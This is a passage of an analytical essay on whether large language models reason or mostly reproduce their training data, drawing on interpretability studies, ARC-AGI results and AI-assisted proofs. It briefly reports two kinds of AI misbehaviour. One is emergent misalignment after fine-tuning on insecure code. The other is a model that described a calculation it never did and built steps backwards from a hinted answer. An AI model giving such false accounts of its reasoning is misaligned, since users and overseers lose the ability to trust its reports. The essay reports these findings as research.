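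Those comparisons are good evidence that the data caused the behaviour, since changing the data made it go away. They are also evidence against the picture of a programmer who puts in one ability at a time, because the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only bad code. Bupe could reply that programmers also write bugs and that this behaviour is one. His claim would then be about what causes a model's behaviour, and would no longer imply that anybody intended or foresaw it.

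### What could count against Bupe's view

Bupe could reply in both cases that the pretraining text already contained examples of the behavior. People on the web catch their own mistakes, and others write maliciously about many subjects. Fine-tuning on insecure code might simply make the malicious text more influential. The tests of DeepSeek-V3-Base support this reply for self-checking. It is also plausible for emergent misalignment, but the comparisons between fine-tuning sets don't test it.

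The problem with this reply is that it can be made about almost any behaviour, because web text covers nearly everything people do. Barrie and Tornberg (2025) encountered this problem in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, which discusses a game where paired models agree on a shared name for something. Other researchers had reported that the models developed social conventions spontaneously, but Barrie and Tornberg argue that the models recognized the game and reproduced conventions from pretraining. As their title indicates, observing the behaviour cannot establish which account is right.

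To test whether self-checking comes from examples in the training data, researchers could remove passages in which a writer notices and corrects an error, pretrain a model on the rest, and then reward it only for correct answers. If the model still learned to check itself, at least one important ability would not have come from examples of it. If it didn't, Bupe's explanation would be much stronger. The experiment would be expensive at DeepSeek's scale but feasible with a small model and open data. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which passages count as examples, because otherwise a defender of Bupe's explanation could always point to something they had left in.

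If choosing data is a form of programming, someone who knows the data well should be able to forecast a model's abilities before training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes that models acquire skills in a predictable order across different data mixtures. If this holds up, forecasting is possible, but the choice of mixture affects the order less than Bupe's view would suggest.

Supporting his word "most" would also require counting how many abilities come from the training data. Wei and colleagues' work led to a list of 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues note that researchers have yet to look for an internal mechanism behind most of them. Tracing each ability to training data would take additional work.

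Anyone making such a count would have to decide how to classify abilities like the clock arithmetic that small networks learn by grokking. The training examples determine the rule, but none of them states it. If Bupe says the data put that ability there, he is claiming that training can find whatever the data imply, which few researchers would deny. If he doesn't, the ability is one of the few that he allows may emerge, and the dispute is over how many others there are.

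## Whether reasoning models reason: chain of thought, ARC-AGI and mathematics

Most LLMs before late 2024 began their answers at once. OpenAI's o1, previewed that September, and its successor o3 first write a long chain of thought, in which they can try an approach, check it and start again. OpenAI trained them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, which was also used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Wolfe explains in *Demystifying Reasoning Models* that the model's "thoughts" are simply the text of this chain. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of o1's steps, according to Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, so outsiders could not inspect the reasoning itself.

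Bupe is not known to have written about o1. His general argument would be that such a model has fitted a function to examples of reasoning and now produces text that resembles them. That may be true, but it leaves out what happens when the model applies that function repeatedly to its own earlier output.

Suppose two switches, a and b, are each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a rule must output yes when exactly one is on and no otherwise. A rule that only adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes when the total passes a threshold can't do this. It must output no when both switches are off and yes when either one is on alone. But if each switch alone pushes the total past the threshold, both together do too, and the rule wrongly outputs yes. If the rule can take two steps, it can first write down c, which is 1 if both switches are on and 0 otherwise, and then output yes if a + b − 2c is at least 1. This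 gives the right answer in all four cases.

Decision Management Community's *On the Road to Universal Learners* quotes a general result that even linear next-token predictors, which are among the simplest such models, can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, provided they train on chains of thought. So a model that only fits a function may still be able to carry out a procedure. However, the condition is consistent with Bupe's view, because the training data must contain the intermediate steps.

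The result also concerns what a model can learn from suitable data, which is different from what an already trained model can solve. Bupe distinguished between "can solve anything" and "can learn anything" in a thread of 20 December 2024. OpenAI's o3 got its first ARC-AGI result on the same day, but he is not known to have been responding to it. The distinction is useful for reasoning models because a model's parameters stay fixed while it works on a problem, so it may solve the problem and retain nothing for the next conversation.

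### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University hold a view close to Bupe's. Fulton Schools' *AI’s not ‘reasoning’ at all* summarizes it as the claim that LLMs do a sophisticated and useful form of structured pattern matching. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reports that chain of thought works well on problems like those in the training data but becomes fragile under even moderate changes, sometimes producing fluent steps that contradict each other. They trained small models from scratch, which let them control the training data exactly but makes it harder to extend the finding to models like o3.

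A second objection is that the written steps may not show how the model got its answer. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* credits the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati with arguing for years that these "reasoning traces" are less than they seem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

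A model may calculate an answer even if its account of the calculation is unreliable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind that article, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using a partial copy of the model built from 30 million "features". Each feature is a unit that often becomes active for one recognizable concept, such as Texas. When the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model's explanation was the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the sum and, in parallel, worked out the last digit from a memorized table of one-digit additions.

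That is partly lookup, and Bupe could fairly cite it as support. But the model also used the same stored sum outside addition problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. So the model had stored a small piece of arithmetic and used it to calculate a publication date.

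Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorized an answer. The model correctly completed a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If it had only memorized "Austin" as the reply, changing its internal features for Texas should not have affected the answer. When the researchers replaced those features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route through Texas, so the model was both recalling an association and combining facts.

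### Planning a rhyme

Bupe disputed one of these results in particular. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They had expected it to choose each word in turn and look for a rhyme only at the end.

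The researchers altered these features to find out whether the model used them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They tested the alteration at different positions in the text, and it had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Earlier words in the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the comparison "like a", and suppressing them led to a different transition.

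In a thread on 30 March 2025, three days after Anthropic published the work, Bupe disputed that a model plans a rhyme ahead. His general account suggests an alternative, though the details here are not his. In a model that has fitted many couplets, "grab it" would bring up stored words that rhyme with it, and those words would make the phrases that usually precede them more likely. This would explain why "rabbit" is active early and why replacing it changes the line.

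It also leaves most of what Anthropic claimed undisputed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. Being able to read the later word off the model's activity is not enough, because a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test with nothing to plan. The "rabbit" features meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition. A planned word can also be a retrieved word under this definition, so Bupe would need a more demanding one, such as one that requires weighing alternatives, to deny that the model had a plan.

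His doubt is better supported as a claim about LLMs in general. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and say that either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Three later papers looked for similar planning in models with published parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the largest model continued "Someone who handles financial records is", its feature for "accountant" made it choose "an" over "a", which means it was planning one word ahead. Suppressing such features made the model worse at choosing "an". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

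Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a model on two couplets with different rhymes and copied its internal state at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the lines to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though information about the rhyme was present at the line break. Changing the state at the last word of the first line did affect those two models, which suggests that they kept using information from that word as they generated the next line.

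The smallest models showed the least evidence of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines when he replaced everything the model had computed at the line break, and in 4 when he didn't. He calls his findings "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since his models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the Llama model that showed no effect at the line break was larger than the Gemma model that showed one.

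### ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet devised the benchmark to measure how well a system adapts to something new. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, this means a solver should need little training on the domain or on any specific task, and Chollet also mentions keeping computation low. The aim is therefore closer to Bupe's "can learn" than his "can solve".

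The preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a surprising and important jump, and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models never had. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the system on the benchmark's public training puzzles.

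Using those puzzles was not contamination in the ordinary sense, because the organizers published them for training and the test puzzles were different. It would have been soft contamination if some training puzzles closely duplicated test puzzles. Even without such duplicates, practice teaches a model the format and the common kinds of rule, such as moving, filling or reflecting shapes. This weakens the claim that o3 adapted to something new, and it makes it unfair to compare o3 with models that had no such practice. At the time of the announcement, ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so the size of the benefit was unknown.

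There is no record of Bupe discussing these scores. Strict lookup explains them poorly, because the answers to the test puzzles weren't public. It also makes it hard to explain why using 172 times as much computation cut the share of failures from 24.3% to 12.5%, since more searching shouldn't help if an answer isn't stored. Generating many candidate solutions and choosing among them could explain the improvement. Bupe could still argue that the model composes those candidates from familiar patterns.

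When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. The drop doesn't show how much the training puzzles had helped, because the model and the amount of computation had both changed. On ARC-AGI-2, a newer set, the released model didn't score above 3% at either setting. A model with a general skill at inferring rules should have done better on the new puzzles, so this result favours Bupe, though they were also designed to be harder for AI.

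A much smaller system complicates both readings. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the programmer mvakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The first score is only loosely comparable with o3's 41%, because the puzzle sets differ. But the network had no web text to draw on and can only solve these puzzles, so a system can score in the forties on ARC-AGI-1 without a vast memory or general intelligence.

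These o3 scores are from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the far stronger models of late 2026 can do. By August 2025, ARC Prize was already reporting on a preview of a third version of the benchmark.

### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year and asks for full proofs, so a program that looked up answers and guessed the rest would score close to zero. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI said it had not built the model specifically for the olympiad, according to *Google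 and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, thought this revealed little. The five solved problems were comparatively easy for an olympiad, and the sixth was very hard. There were no problems of intermediate difficulty to show the limit of the models' ability. The identical scores from two laboratories are consistent with that explanation.

The result still rules out lookup of stored solutions, for the same reason that fresh IQ questions do, but it is weaker evidence against blending. Teenagers have to be able to solve olympiad problems in a few hours, and they prepare by learning techniques from past papers. A model that had absorbed thousands of published solutions could do well by recognizing which technique a new problem needed. Bupe is not known to have commented on the olympiad, but his general argument would apply best here.

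### Problems with no known answer

The training data can't have contained somebody's solution to a problem that was still open. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

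Looking up a known proof could not have solved this problem, because mathematicians had searched for one for more than 160 years without success. Smooth interpolation between known proofs doesn't explain the result either. Proofs, unlike numbers, can't be averaged, and changing a single symbol in a correct proof may make it worthless. Bupe is not known to have discussed the result. A sceptic who shares his outlook could use several replies to defend different parts of his view.

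One reply is that a human guided the work. Alpöge says he steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This reply preserves Bupe's claim that impressive results show less about a model than its makers say, because an expert deserves some of the credit. It doesn't support his claim about lookup, because Alpöge had no finished proof to pass on. It also seems to apply less well to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, according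 to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026).

The sceptic can also say that the model recombined known methods, which preserves the broader claim that LLMs blend what they have seen. But nearly all mathematicians build on known methods too, so blending in this sense doesn't distinguish the model from a person who reasons. At least one AI proof also seems to go beyond recombining known methods. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's release that month of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimization problems. It reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

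The reply that best fits Bupe's view of intelligence is search with a checker. If the model makes guesses and a separate program throws out the wrong ones, the correctness comes from the program. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model suggests the right next step one time in ten. If a checker could approve each right step before the model moved on, about 10,000 guesses would be enough. If the proof were checked only at the end, the chance that one attempt succeeds would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. So a checker could turn a mediocre guesser into a successful prover, and Bupe could still claim that the guessing itself is not intelligent.

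Lean can't do quite what this example requires, though. It confirms that a step is valid, but countless valid steps don't bring a proof any closer. Something else has to judge which ones do, and in the Riemann case that was Claude, Alpöge or both. A checker can also be used only after the proof has been found, too late to have guided the search. For example, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found that proof on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later.
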